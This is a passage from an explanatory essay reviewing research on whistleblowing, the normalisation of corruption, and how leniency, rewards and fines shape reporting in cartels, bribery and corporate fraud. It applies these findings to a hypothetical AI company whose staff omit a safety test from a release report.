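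Campana and Varese used the transcripts to record how often each pair of members was in contact, whether the two had shared information about violent acts, and whether they had relevant family ties. They then estimated how strongly violence and kinship were each associated with contact. Because the same person appears in many pairs, ordinary statistical tests would make the results look more certain than they were, so the researchers used the Multivariate Quadratic Assignment Procedure, which repeatedly reshuffles the members' identities and checks how often an equally strong association appears by chance.

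In both groups, members who had shared information about violence were in contact more often. Kinship also mattered, especially in the Camorra clan, where pairs of the boss's close relatives were in contact more often. But sharing information about violence was more strongly associated with contact than kinship was, even in the clan, which was built around a family. This association also held for tasks that did not require violence, such as obtaining clean bank accounts, and for money laundering in new territories, where violence could do harm.

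In Washington Monthly, Henry Farrell quotes a passage from the study which suggests that the clan's boss understood the principle. When he ordered a murder, he told all the gunmen to shoot together and to fire at least once each, so nobody could later claim to have been a bystander.

The telephone data are better evidence that shared secrets accompany cooperation than that they cause it. Members may have discussed violence mainly with people they already trusted and worked with often. The results for non-violent tasks show that the association did not come only from planning violent jobs together, but trust could still have come first. Campana and Varese also measured how often members spoke to each other, not whether they refused to speak to the police. Unlike members of either group, employees of an AI company have contracts and courts, so they have less need to hold secrets about each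 other in order to work together, though they can still fear exposure once they have something to hide.

Campana suggests that the state can use plea bargaining to make compromising information less valuable, because information about an act is compromising only if the act carries a penalty. However, a plea bargain cannot protect a person's reputation.

### When participants stop seeing a failure

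A hostage works only if its owner knows that there is something to fear. Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, describe how the members of an organisation can come to take corruption for granted. They identify three processes that reinforce each other:

- **Institutionalisation:** an initial corrupt decision becomes part of the organisation's structures and routines.
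- **Rationalisation:** members develop self-serving justifications for the practice and may even come to admire it.
- **Socialisation:** newcomers learn from colleagues to see the practice as permissible or desirable.

Suppose the engineer in the release-report example once left out a test because the equipment had broken. Nobody objected, so he later left out a test he thought was badly designed, and then one with an inconvenient result. The team copied each report from the last one, and soon the form had no space for explaining omissions. Colleagues told each other that customers never read the details and that other companies left out tests too. When a new evaluator asked about a gap in the numbering, a friendly colleague assured her that gaps were normal. By the time the cyberattack test was left out, these habits kept people quiet without any threats.

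In the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*, Anand says that corrupt behaviour usually "creeps up on people" who did not set out to be corrupt. Aizawa (2019), in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?*, summarises the model as one in which corruption begins with leaders and then becomes routine. A follow-up paper, also called *Business as usual*, argues that employees can use shared justifications to neutralise their regret. The guilt that might otherwise push a participant to report is then much weaker.

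The same processes can apply to conduct other than corruption. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a firm where lying had been central to commercial success since its foundation and employees accepted it as an ordinary part of their work. They concluded that institutionalisation, rationalisation and socialisation had to fit together even more closely there than in studies of corruption. This is relevant to AI companies, where a misleading test report may break no law, so staff have no obvious legal line that they would notice crossing.

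Ashforth and Anand write that corrupt people tend not to see themselves as corrupt. If so, leniency would do little to make them report, because they do not think they have anything to confess. A newcomer or outside reviewer may notice the problem more easily, though the newcomer may stop noticing it after learning the team's habits. It is difficult to know how often participants are sincere, because someone who kept quiet out of fear has good reason to claim afterwards that the practice seemed normal.

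People can also feel pressure from a shared justification they don't believe. Quinteros, Villena and Villena (2019), in *Whistleblowing Behavior in Organizations*, quote a Monsanto executive who reported improper accounting to the SEC. He recalled that everyone around him was "saying it's perfectly fine", and that they all held stock options and so had money at risk. Monsanto settled the case for $80 million, and the executive received a $22 million award. Quinteros and colleagues infer from the case that reporting a practice becomes harder as more people in the organisation support it. The executive's colleagues could have stayed silent because they sincerely believed the accounting was fine, because they had money at stake, or both.

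Normalisation can also end suddenly. If a similar omission at another company caused a public scandal, the engineer, evaluator and manager might all realise at once what they had signed. Their old drafts and messages would then become compromising, and each could expose the others, even though they had never thought of threatening one another.

### Silence without guilt

Colleagues who took no part in a failure often keep quiet too. *Black sheep and walls of silence* (Muehlheusser and Roider, 2008) opens with the case of a DaimlerChrysler test driver who tailgated another car on a German motorway in 2003. The other driver lost control, and she and her two-year-old daughter died. The case depended on when the test driver had set out and arrived, but his colleagues said they could not remember. The court convicted him on the evidence of two other motorists. Muehlheusser and Roider also cite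 an anonymous survey of US police officers, in which 46% said they had witnessed misconduct and concealed it. Their most common reason was fear of ostracism.

The economists Muehlheusser and Roider explain such silence by the value of future cooperation. For example, a police officer needs backup in dangerous situations, and a doctor may depend on colleagues to refer patients. Muehlheusser and Roider leave aside teams in which everyone is guilty, whose silence they find less puzzling.

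In one model, an honest colleague and a potential "black sheep" can work together for two periods. In each period, the black sheep decides whether to misbehave, and the honest colleague then decides whether to report him. The honest colleague is either conscientious and finds reporting easy, or reluctant and finds it hard. The black sheep does not know which, but he can learn something from whether the colleague reports him in the first period.

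Suppose that, in each period, the honest colleague gets 20 from working together and 5 from working alone. He loses 4 if the black sheep misbehaves, and gains 2 in satisfaction if he reports it. The black sheep gets 10 from working together and 11 from working alone, and misbehaving adds 4, so he stays in the team only if he has a good chance of getting away with it.

| Conscientious colleague's choice in period 1 | Gain from reporting now | Value of period 2 | Total |
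|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 2 | 5, because the black sheep leaves | 7 |
| Keeps quiet | 0 | 20 − 4 + 2 = 18 | 18 |

The conscientious colleague keeps quiet in the first period, even though he dislikes the misbehaviour and finds reporting easy. In the second period he has no future cooperation to lose, so he reports, which explains the final 2 in the table. A reluctant colleague, who loses 2 by reporting, has nothing to gain from it in either period.

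The silence can persist even when most people are conscientious. If the black sheep thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague is conscientious, and being reported would reduce his payoff by 4.4, his expected payoff in the second period is 10 + 4 − 0.6 × 4.4 = 11.36. This is slightly more than the 11 he would get alone, so he stays and misbehaves again. If his colleague had reported him in the first period, he would have known he could not get away with it and left.

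This kind of silence is most robust in what Muehlheusser and Roider call asymmetric teams, where the honest member needs the team more than the black sheep does. If both need the team, the black sheep's threat to leave is not credible. In the equilibria that Muehlheusser and Roider consider plausible in that case, the black sheep behaves because any misbehaviour would be reported. A junior evaluator who relies on a senior engineer with job offers from rival AI companies would be in an asymmetric team, and she might keep quiet about the missing test even if she had never signed the report.

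Insiders may also stay silent out of loyalty. Bergemann and Aven argue that members of a close group want to protect one another and the group's reputation, whereas Muehlheusser and Roider's honest colleague thinks only of what he would lose. In Bergemann and Aven's survey of US federal employees, described earlier, people who rated their unit's teamwork higher were less likely to report a wrongdoer inside it and more likely to report one outside it.

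Of the employees who knew of actual wrongdoing, 54% had reported it. Employees who rated teamwork lowest were more likely to report someone in their own unit than an outsider. Bergemann and Aven suggest that in a divided group, people may report a colleague out of rivalry or revenge.

The survey also asked employees how likely they would be to report various kinds of wrongdoer in future. Among 33,755 respondents, those who rated teamwork higher were again less willing to report a colleague in their unit and more willing to report a federal employee outside it. But both differences were tiny, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation between the lowest and highest teamwork ratings, measured against each person's own answers about other wrongdoers.

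In the survey, poor teamwork may be a result of reporting a colleague rather than a cause of it. Bergemann and Aven repeated the analysis without the whistleblowers who had faced unhappy colleagues or superiors, threats or reprisals, and without those who got credit from management, and then with only those who had remained anonymous. The link between poor teamwork and reporting held each time.

In a separate experiment, Bergemann and Aven randomly assigned employed Americans to read about a close or a divided team, and about wrongdoing by a member of that team or by someone outside it. The 294 people in the final sample then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to report it. Those who read about a close team were less willing to report a teammate (p < 0.001) and more willing to report an outsider (p = 0.025) than those who read about a divided team. This is good evidence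 that closeness affects whether people intend to report wrongdoing, but the participants did not risk losing real colleagues.

### How to tell the explanations apart

In the release-report example, the safety evaluator signed a report that no longer included one of the tests. She may say nothing because she fears that colleagues will expose her own part, considers such omissions normal, will need the engineer's help later, or is loyal to him. These explanations differ on what would make her more likely to report.

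| Change in her situation | Fear of exposure | Normalisation | Need for cooperation | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never signed the report | More likely | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The company credibly promises not to punish her for signing | More likely | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| She can report anonymously | Little change if an inquiry would find her signature | Little change | More likely | Little change |
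| The engineer leaves the company | Little change if he keeps the evidence | Little change | More likely, unless she needs others who would resent a report | Little change if they stay friends |
| Training shows her why omitted tests matter | Little change | More likely | Little change | Little change |

Muehlheusser and Roider point out that anonymity should matter less if people keep quiet because they want to favour their teammates. In Bergemann and Aven's check on anonymous whistleblowers, closeness still went with less reporting inside the unit, which fits loyalty somewhat better than fear of losing cooperation. But the survey recorded only whether whistleblowers had remained anonymous, and employees who kept quiet may have doubted that they would be if they reported.

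The evaluator could also have several reasons for staying silent. If she fears punishment and also likes the engineer, a promise not to punish her might not get her to speak, even though her fear was real. A company could learn more by comparing teammates who signed the report with those who didn't, since they share colleagues and habits. But the signers might be more senior or closer to the engineer, so the fairest comparison would be between people whose signatures depended on something arbitrary, such as who was on duty that day.

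## Laboratory experiments on who reports and under what rules

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign who gains from misconduct, who suffers from it and who only watches, whereas chance rarely decides who signs a misleading report at a company. They can then change the cost of reporting and see who reports. Some experiments compare people who gain from misconduct with people who do not, though neither group is guilty of anything. Others compare legal rules in cartel and bribery schemes, where everyone involved is guilty. None of the experiments described here tests whether guilty insiders report less often than innocent ones, so the effect of guilt has to be inferred by combining the two kinds of evidence.

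### Whether gaining from misconduct lowers reporting

Schmolke and Utikal ran the first of their two experiments with 505 students at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. They circulated the results as a working paper in 2016 and published them in the *Journal of Business Economics* in 2025.

The students play in groups of five, and each starts with 100 points. Player A can leave the points as they are or switch to a division that gives A and B 120 points each, cuts C to 60 and leaves D and E at 100. The instructions use neutral words, but the researchers treat the switch as misconduct. B, C and D learn what A did. E acts as the authority and finds out only if one of them reports it. E can then deduct any number of points from A.

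B, C and D each decide in advance whether they would report a switch. The computer picks one of them at random and carries out that person's decision, so nobody can rely on the others to report. Reporting costs 6 points, or 30 cents, to represent the strain of whistleblowing.

Different groups played under six different rules. The table gives the share of players in each role who chose to report.

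| Rule | Gained from the switch (B) | Unaffected (D) | Lost from the switch (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Instruction to report, with no penalty for silence | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of 10 points | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of 50 points | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 points for silence | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 points for silence | 94% | 89% | 100% |

Without incentives, victims reported far more often than anyone else. The difference between players who gained and unaffected players was not statistically significant. Each role had only 17 people, so 12% and 18% represent two and three people. When Schmolke and Utikal pooled all six rules, players who gained were about 10 percentage points less likely to report than unaffected players, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

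The clearest sign that gaining from wrongdoing discourages reporting is that, with the small reward, most of the unaffected players reported but fewer than half of those who had gained did. A fine of the same size was much more effective with the players who had gained. This is surprising, because both rules make reporting 4 points better than silence. With the reward, a player who reports loses 6 points and receives 10; with the fine, a player loses 6 by reporting or 10 by keeping quiet. Schmolke and Utikal suggest that people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, or that they dislike risk, since a player who chooses to report does not know whether the computer will pick them to collect the reward. A fine may also give people an excuse for reporting someone who did them a favour.

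Player B benefits from the switch but did not choose it. E can take points only from A, so B's reluctance to report cannot come from fear of punishment. B also keeps the extra 20 points after reporting. The experiment therefore leaves out the main reasons a participant might keep quiet. In the release-report example, B most resembles the salesperson whose bonus depends on the release, but she has more reason to stay silent than B did because she could lose the bonus if the release stopped.

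Six of the 18 players in role A made the switch when the reward was 50 points, compared with one of 17 when there was no incentive. This may worry supporters of rewards, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the experiment was not designed to explain it.

Schmolke and Utikal's second experiment, with 364 students in Nuremberg and Munich, varied how the misconduct affected the authority. Among victims, 76% reported when the authority also lost points, 44% when it was unaffected and 41% when it gained. Victims had reason to hold back when the authority gained, because it then deducted only about 8 points from the wrongdoer on average, compared with 73 when it lost. Players who gained from the misconduct or were unaffected by it seldom reported in any version. A manager whose bonus depends on a release date resembles the authority that gained, so employees may see little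 point in reporting a missing test to him even if he promises not to punish them.

### Whether compromising information binds people together

Gambetta and Przepiorka tested whether people can use evidence of each other's misdeeds to make a risky deal work. They had 186 students at the University of Bologna play the "venture game", in which two players each decide whether to stay out of a joint venture or trust the other. If either stays out, both get €4.50. If both trust, a coin toss gives one of them control of the proceeds. That player can share, so that each gets €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the other with a loss of €1.

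If both partners in a venture would take the money, each can expect to earn 0.5 × 8.50 − 0.5 × 1 = €3.75, less than the €4.50 from staying out. Selfish players who expect others to be selfish too therefore never start one.

The experiment had three parts, and players met a new partner in every round. In the first part, they played eight rounds without knowing what would follow. Those who took the money three or more times then got the label "hawk" and the rest became "doves", which made 94 hawks and 92 doves. The hawk label recorded past misconduct, but it became compromising only if somebody could use it to cause harm.

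In half the design, a player who learned that a partner was a hawk could pay 50 cents after the round to impose a €4 penalty on them, while in the other half the label carried no such penalty. The computer showed everyone's label automatically in the second part, and players chose whether to show their own in the third.

| | No penalty available | Penalty available for known hawks |
|---|---|---|
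| Labels shown automatically | Hawks mostly cheated each other | Hawks cooperated more with each other, but less than doves did |
| Players choose whether to show labels | Hawks mostly cheated each other | Hawks who both showed their labels cooperated about as much as doves |

When the computer revealed the labels, the penalty increased cooperation between hawks (p = 0.032). The increase was larger when both hawks had revealed themselves voluntarily (p < 0.001). Labels alone made no difference, so hawks were not simply favouring members of their own group.

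The threat works only if people are willing to carry it out. A hawk who takes the money gets €8.50, or €4.50 if penalised. If a fraction v of partners would pay to penalise cheating, taking the money earns 8.50 − 4v euros on average and sharing earns €6.50, so sharing is better when v is more than one half. A purely selfish partner would never spend 50 cents on revenge once the round was over, so the cooperation depended on people expecting many hawks to take revenge.

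Few hawks took advantage of this. They were less likely to reveal their labels when the penalty existed than when it did not (p = 0.004), the reverse of what Gambetta and Przepiorka had predicted. Most seem to have feared exposure. The hawks who did reveal their labels may already have been unusually shrewd or cooperative, so their success probably overstates how well the strategy would work for everyone. The version with automatic labels is a fairer test. It is also closer to the release-report example, where compromising drafts and messages build up without anyone offering them as a guarantee.

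The experiment measured whether people kept a bargain, not whether they reported wrongdoing to protect others. Still, it shows that mutual exposure can help people who have no other reason to trust each other. It also shows that this protection would fail if the engineer believed the manager would never harm himself to expose a colleague, because the manager's threat would then have little effect.

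### Groups that avoid people who report

A person who reports may also lose the chance to work with others. Reuben and Stephenson's *Nobody Likes a Rat* (2013) describes an experiment in which group members could lie for personal gain and others could report them. In groups with fixed membership, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their members, they generally shunned people who had reported, even in groups where nobody lied. Dishonest people could then form groups where lying was common and nobody reported it.

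This penalty falls on innocent and guilty people alike, so it isn't evidence that guilt keeps people quiet. But it suggests how honest and dishonest people could become separated over time. If teams at an AI company choose who joins them for the next release, even careful teams might not want an evaluator who had reported a missing test. A team that wanted to omit tests could pick an evaluator who had never made such a report.

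### Leniency and rewards in cartel experiments

In cartel experiments, everyone who joins the cartel risks a fine. The players act as firms selling the same or similar products. They can agree on a high price, and each then decides whether to keep the agreement, undercut the others or report the cartel.

Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2003), in *Blowing the Whistle*, pointed out that leniency could help a cartel by giving its members a way to punish one another. In their experiment, firms met in the market only once. According to Schmolke and Utikal's summary of the published results, leniency led to fewer cartels and lower prices than fines alone. But when the firm that reported also received the fines paid by the other members, many cartels formed and prices were high.

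In an experiment by Hinloopen and Soetevent, leniency also reduced cartels when groups of three firms set prices over many rounds. The first firm to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid in full. Schmolke and Utikal cite this experiment as having similar results.

In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo had pairs of players compete repeatedly as firms, which could form a cartel by discussing prices before setting them. Even without leniency, some players reported a partner who had undercut them, although they had to pay a fine themselves. Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices that cartels charged, because the fear of being reported deterred members from undercutting each other.

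Leniency reduced the number of cartels further, but the cartels that still formed became more stable. After a conviction, firms were less likely to collude again and prices were lower. Bigoni and colleagues think that players foresaw this and were therefore more reluctant to betray a partner. Spagnolo's theory had implied the opposite, since he expected a smaller chance of renewed collusion to make the threat of a price war less credible. Selection could also explain the higher prices. If leniency discouraged the pairs who trusted each other least, the remaining cartels would have been stronger on average even if no pair had changed its behaviour.

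| | Apesteguia and colleagues: firms meet once | Bigoni and colleagues: firms meet repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency compared with fines alone | Fewer cartels, lower prices | Fewer cartels, higher prices in those that survived |
| Reward added to leniency | Many cartels, high prices | Very high reporting, lower prices, but more cartels than with leniency alone |

Both experiments suggest that a reward can attract people into cartels, plausibly because a firm can profit by joining a cartel in order to report it. In the repeated market, players reported cartels so regularly that prices fell, but in the one-off market prices stayed high, so the reward apparently did not create enough distrust. The reward therefore failed in both experiments if judged only by the number of cartels, but succeeded in the repeated market if judged by prices.

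Bigoni and colleagues also tried excluding a cartel's ringleader from leniency. This did not change how many cartels formed, but prices rose, probably because the other firm no longer had to fear that the ringleader would report it. The same could happen at an AI company that offered an amnesty to everyone except the engineer who deleted a test. The engineer would have little reason to come forward, so the evaluator and manager would have less reason to report quickly.

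Another experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, published in 2015, varied the size of the fine and the chance that the authority would discover the cartel without a report. Larger fines deterred cartels whatever that chance was, especially when leniency was available. Even when the authority is unlikely to discover a cartel itself, a fine can still matter if a partner can trigger it. Gambetta and Przepiorka note that players in this experiment also used reports to punish partners who broke the cartel agreement, even though reporting was costly.

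This is encouraging for AI companies in one respect. Even if a regulator has almost no chance of noticing a missing test, the people who signed the report could still worry that one of them will disclose it, provided that whoever does so escapes a loss the others would suffer.

### Reporting in bribery experiments

In bribery experiments, as in the bribery model described earlier, the two sides usually act one after the other. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing good and bad Whistle-blowers to the Lab*, paired 102 students in Munich as clients and officials and kept each pair together for ten rounds.

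The client needs a permit and can apply honestly, offer a bribe or stay out of the market. The official can grant an honest application or demand a bribe first. The client can offer a bribe of up to 20 points. Each point is worth three times as much to the official, on the assumption that officials are poorer. The official can then return the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or do the client an illegal favour. The favour brings the client 28 points, costs the official 6 and takes 48 from other participants, who represent the public.

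In one version, nobody can report. In another, either side can report, and both then lose their gains from the bribe. In a third, the official can report after receiving the bribe and keep its value minus 3 points.

| | Nobody can report | A report costs both sides their gains | An official who reports keeps the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed corrupt deals in ten rounds | 2.83 | 3.57 | 2.37 |
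| Completed honest deals in ten rounds | 1.75 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Officials who did the favour after getting a bribe | 43% | 71% | 43% |

Treating the two sides equally let clients report an official who demanded a bribe, which they did in about 22% of cases, and officials approved honest applications more often. The drawback was that clients could also report an official who took the money and did nothing. They did so in 40% of such cases, even though reporting lost them 6 points, and none reported an official who had done the favour. At that stage, clients used reporting only to punish a partner who had cheated them, and officials responded by keeping their side of the bargain.

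This threat mattered most for fairly small bribes of 5 to 9 points. Officials who received one did the favour 74% of the time when both sides stood to lose equally, compared with 33% when nobody could report. With larger bribes, officials usually did the favour anyway, probably because they wanted more bribes in later rounds.

When officials could report and keep the money, they did so in about a third of the cases in which they received a bribe. Most of those who decided not to do the favour reported rather than simply pocketing the money, because reporting protected them from the client's revenge. The average number of corrupt deals was 2.83 without reporting, 3.57 with equal treatment and 2.37 with special treatment for officials. The rise from 2.83 to 3.57 and the fall from 3.57 to 2.37 were significant only at the 10% level, and only 12, 21 and 18 pairs respectively played the three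 versions. Schikora reports no test of whether 2.37 is lower than 2.83, so special treatment may only have reversed the increase seen with equal treatment.

Schikora calls this special treatment leniency, but it is more generous than cancelling a penalty and in practice works much like a reward, because the official keeps the proceeds of the crime.

Punishing bribers more mildly than officials can increase corruption as well as reporting. In *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Collusive Bribery*, Engel, Goerg and Yu (2016) ran the same experiment in Bonn and Shanghai, comparing equal punishment with a milder penalty for the briber. With the milder penalty, bribers were more likely to report and officials were more likely to grant the favour. In Shanghai, people also offered bribes more often. Corruption rose along with reporting because the briber's threat to report had become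 credible.

Engel and colleagues contrast this with harassment bribes, which officials demand for something the payer is already entitled to. Punishing the payer more mildly has been effective in such cases. Someone who paid for a permit they were entitled to can report the official without losing an illegal favour, whereas a willing briber mainly wants the official to deliver. An evaluator whose manager won't approve her routine leave until she signs a misleading report is more like the victim of a harassment bribe. If she asks for a promotion in return for signing, she is more like the willing briber.

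Rewards can also break up willing partnerships, but the effect depends on who can claim them. Abbink and Wu (2017), in *Reward self-reporting to deter corruption*, compared rules that let both the client and the official report themselves for a reward with rules that let only one of them do so. Bribes and corrupt favours fell strongly when both could report, but there was no significant effect when only one could.

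An earlier version of the study, *Reward Self-Reporting to Deter Corruption* (Wu and Abbink, 2013), found that rewards had a strong effect when the two sides did not expect to meet again but only a weak one when they did. The bribery example used earlier, in which an official could expect 26 from a deal, shows why. A reward of 30 is worth more than one such deal but much less than five, which would bring him 130. Colleagues who expect to work on many releases together may therefore need a larger reward than an outside reviewer hired for a single report.

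### Why the bribery results differ

Treating one side more mildly reduced corrupt deals in Schikora's experiment, increased them in Engel and colleagues', and made no significant difference in Abbink and Wu's. Much of this difference can be explained by who had already delivered their part of the deal.

Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model predicts both of the first two results. In Engel and colleagues' experiment, the briber pays first, so milder punishment protects the person most exposed to cheating. In Schikora's, the official has already received the bribe and still owes a favour, so letting the official report and keep the money makes it safe to cheat.

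The point of comparison also differs. Schikora's special treatment for officials looks effective compared with a rule that had increased corruption, but the improvement over having no reporting is small and could be due to chance. This fits Abbink and Wu's finding that giving only one side the right to report does little.

Abbink and Wu's success with two-sided reporting depended on rewards. *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese law, concludes that reducing the penalty for both sides without rewarding either can weaken the incentive to report. A reward lets each side profit by betraying a partner who has kept the bargain, which leniency alone usually does not.

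As described earlier, granting leniency only to the outside reviewer could help him secure another contract in return for endorsing the release report. Granting it only to the manager could instead tempt the manager to accept the endorsement and then report the reviewer. That would undermine the bargain, but the policy would also protect the more powerful of the two, which a company might find hard to defend. Offering both of them a reward larger than what they hope to gain from each other would avoid this choice but cost more.

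### Rewards and the judgement of other people

Offering money could discourage some whistleblowers if they want to act from principle or fear that others will see them as greedy. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo examined this in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). In their experiment, a manager can break the law to benefit everyone in a firm at the public's expense, and an employee can report it. In some versions, members of the public can then express approval or disapproval of the employee.

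Rewards made employees more likely to report and did little to weaken the effect of social judgement. The prospect of social judgement encouraged reporting when the public was more aware of the harm and discouraged reporting when the public was less aware.

The employees in this experiment benefited from the violation but had not broken the law themselves. Someone who took part in the wrongdoing might expect a harsher judgement, especially if they collect a reward for exposing it. The result is still relevant to AI companies, where a missing safety test may have harmed nobody yet and outsiders may not understand why it matters. An evaluator who considers reporting it could then expect more blame than praise. A company or regulator could improve her position by publicly explaining the danger, even if it had no money for rewards.

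### What students playing for small sums cannot show

The sums in these experiments are tiny compared with what a career is worth. In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, player B gained €1 from the misconduct, and the larger reward was worth €2.50. In Schikora's, a client paid 36 cents to report a cheating official. A reward that persuades most students to report may not persuade an engineer who could lose his job and company shares. A student may also spend 36 cents on revenge when a real client, facing a prison sentence, would hesitate.

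Anonymity also removes some of the strongest reasons for silence. Schmolke and Utikal's players reported by choosing an option on a screen, and nobody could retaliate against them. Schmolke and Utikal expect a threat of retaliation to offset at least part of the effect of incentives. The players were also not reporting a friend, and experiments of 35 or 90 minutes are too short to reproduce how omitted tests become normal over several years.

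Fines for silence look more effective in the laboratory than they could be in practice. The computer had a record of which players had seen the misconduct, and it fined every selected player who kept quiet. An authority that needs whistleblowers usually does not know who saw the misconduct, so Schmolke and Utikal think rewards are likely to work better outside the laboratory. A company with good records could come closer to the experiment once it suspected that a test was missing, because its document history would show who had opened the draft that still contained the test.

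The wording of the instructions can also affect the results. Most of these experiments avoid words such as "bribe" so that players respond to the incentives rather than the label. When Engel and colleagues described their game as corruption, all the effects remained but became smaller. Some people evidently bring moral views that don't come from the payment rules. At an AI company, these views could be weaker than in a bribery case, because staff may disagree about whether leaving out a test was wrong.

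These limits affect the percentages more than the comparisons between rules. There is little reason to expect 12% of beneficiaries to report in a real company. It is more plausible that a threat to report would make a corrupt deal safer there too, since both Schikora and Engel et al. observed this effect, in three cities and with different games.

With a small change, Schmolke and Utikal's game could provide the missing test of guilt. Chance would decide whether B only receives the extra 20 points or has to approve the switch, and E could deduct points from a B who had approved it. Under the rule with a reward of 50, E deducted about 42 points from A on average. If E treated a guilty B the same way, B would gain 50 − 6 − 42 = 2 points by reporting, while an innocent B would still gain 44. A third version could offer the guilty B full leniency, which would restore the gain of 44 points. If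 the guilty B then reported as often as the innocent one, fear of punishment would explain any difference between them without leniency. If the guilty B still reported less often, shame or loyalty to A would be a better explanation, and cancelling the penalty would not be enough to remove the difference.

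## Evidence from company records and known whistleblowers

Company records and case histories cover people whose careers and savings were at stake. But these people were not randomly assigned to gain from the wrongdoing, take part in it or only watch. Most of the evidence also concerns wrongdoing that eventually came to light.

### Stock options at firms accused of misreporting

A stock option is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. An employee with options on 2,000 shares at $45 each would make $10,000 by using them when the shares trade at $50. If news of false accounts cut the share price by 20%, to $40, the employee would make nothing by using them, while someone who owned the shares outright would lose only a fifth of their value. An employee who knows about the false accounts therefore has a strong reason to keep quiet, at least until they have used the options and sold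 the shares.

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies that misreport give more stock options to employees below the top executives. The study started from shareholder lawsuits that accused companies of misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The sample had 784 cases at 663 firms, according to Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches. The control group was every firm in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, without an alleged violation. ProMarket, an economics publication, reports the averages that Call presented at a conference in Toronto.

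| Firms | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a share of all the firm's shares |
|---|---|
| Control firms | 1.62% |
| Misreporting firms, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting firms, during it | 2.49% |
| Misreporting firms, afterwards | 1.67% |
| During the misreporting, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| During the misreporting, where no employee did | 2.44% |

Misreporting firms without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than those with one. Posner (2016), in a summary that quotes the study by Call and colleagues, reports that the options employees already held equaled 6.14% of shares in firms without a whistleblower and 3.47% in firms with one. The researchers conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to stay quiet.

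Much of the gap in grants between misreporting and control firms existed before the misreporting began. Misreporting firms granted 0.55 percentage points more than the control firms' average before the violations and 0.87 points more during them, so only 0.32 points of the gap appeared with the misreporting.

The firms with a whistleblower granted even less in options than the control firms. Perhaps employees reported them because they had never tried to buy silence. But the raw averages would look the same if whistleblowing were more common in industries that grant few options.

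### Other explanations of the pattern

In the same issue of the journal, Sloan (2016) objected in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* that the evidence was largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. Call and colleagues partly agree. In a passage that Posner quotes, they call their evidence "circumstantial" because they cannot observe why employees did or did not report.

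Sloan suggested two other reasons why misreporting and options might go together. A company short of cash may pay its staff in options and may also be more tempted to misreport. Alternatively, misreporting may come first and inflate the share price, which makes options a cheap way to pay people. Bergman and Jenter found that firms grant options widely when employees are likely to be too optimistic about the company's shares. False accounts could create that optimism, and optimistic employees may not suspect anything worth reporting.

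Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested Sloan's two explanations, a shortage of cash and overpriced shares, on 9,508 yearly company records from 2004 to 2016. They studied earnings management, which means presenting or arranging a company's business to mislead people about its performance. Companies whose ordinary employees had more options did more of it, and neither explanation accounted for the link, although there was some evidence that a shortage of cash affected how many options companies granted. The study did not cover whistleblowing, so it does not settle Sloan's objection to the whistleblower figures.

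The sample also excludes firms whose wrongdoing was never caught. Call and colleagues note that some of these firms may have granted even more options, in which case the study would understate how much options discourage whistleblowing. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, adds that whistleblowers targeted only about 10% of the companies in the sample. The 1.37% figure therefore comes from a small group.

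### A stake in the share price is a shared gain, not shared guilt

An employee who holds options and knows the accounts are false, but had no part in falsifying them, is a beneficiary. Reporting could cost her thousands of dollars, but she has no penalty to fear, and colleagues cannot threaten to expose her. Leniency would not change her decision, though a reward larger than her expected loss might. The difference between 1.37% and 2.44% could therefore arise even if nobody who stayed silent was guilty of anything.

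Options might also lead employees to take part in the earnings management that benefits them. Holderness and colleagues found that the extra earnings management came from business decisions, such as giving customers overly generous credit or producing too much stock to lower the cost per item. In their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), they note that ordinary employees have more opportunity than executives to manage earnings this way because they work more closely with the business processes. The link between options and earnings management was stronger in firms with fewer employees and weaker in firms with more independent boards. But they could not tell whether employees or executives had started the practices.

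If stock options draw employees into wrongdoing, firms that grant many options will have more staff who fear punishment as well as more who fear losing money. Call and colleagues' figures cannot separate the two fears because they do not show who took part. A better test would compare people with similar options at the same firm, some of whom worked on the false accounts and some of whom did not.

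A stake in the company could even encourage reporting. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a paper on executives, describes the argument that long-term shareholders benefit if someone stops a fraud before it gets out of control, but also cites evidence that people with shares often act against the company's long-term interests. The effect may depend largely on when the person can sell. An AI engineer who expects to sell company shares next month gains if a missing safety test stays hidden until then, while one who must hold them for years could lose more from a later disaster than from a delayed release.

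### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the discovery. That person was often not the one the press called the whistleblower. On average, share prices fell by 20% in the two days around the revelation.

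In about 30% of cases, the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Employees uncovered 17% of the remaining 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, uncovered 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%. The employees' share may be higher, because some could have secretly tipped off journalists.

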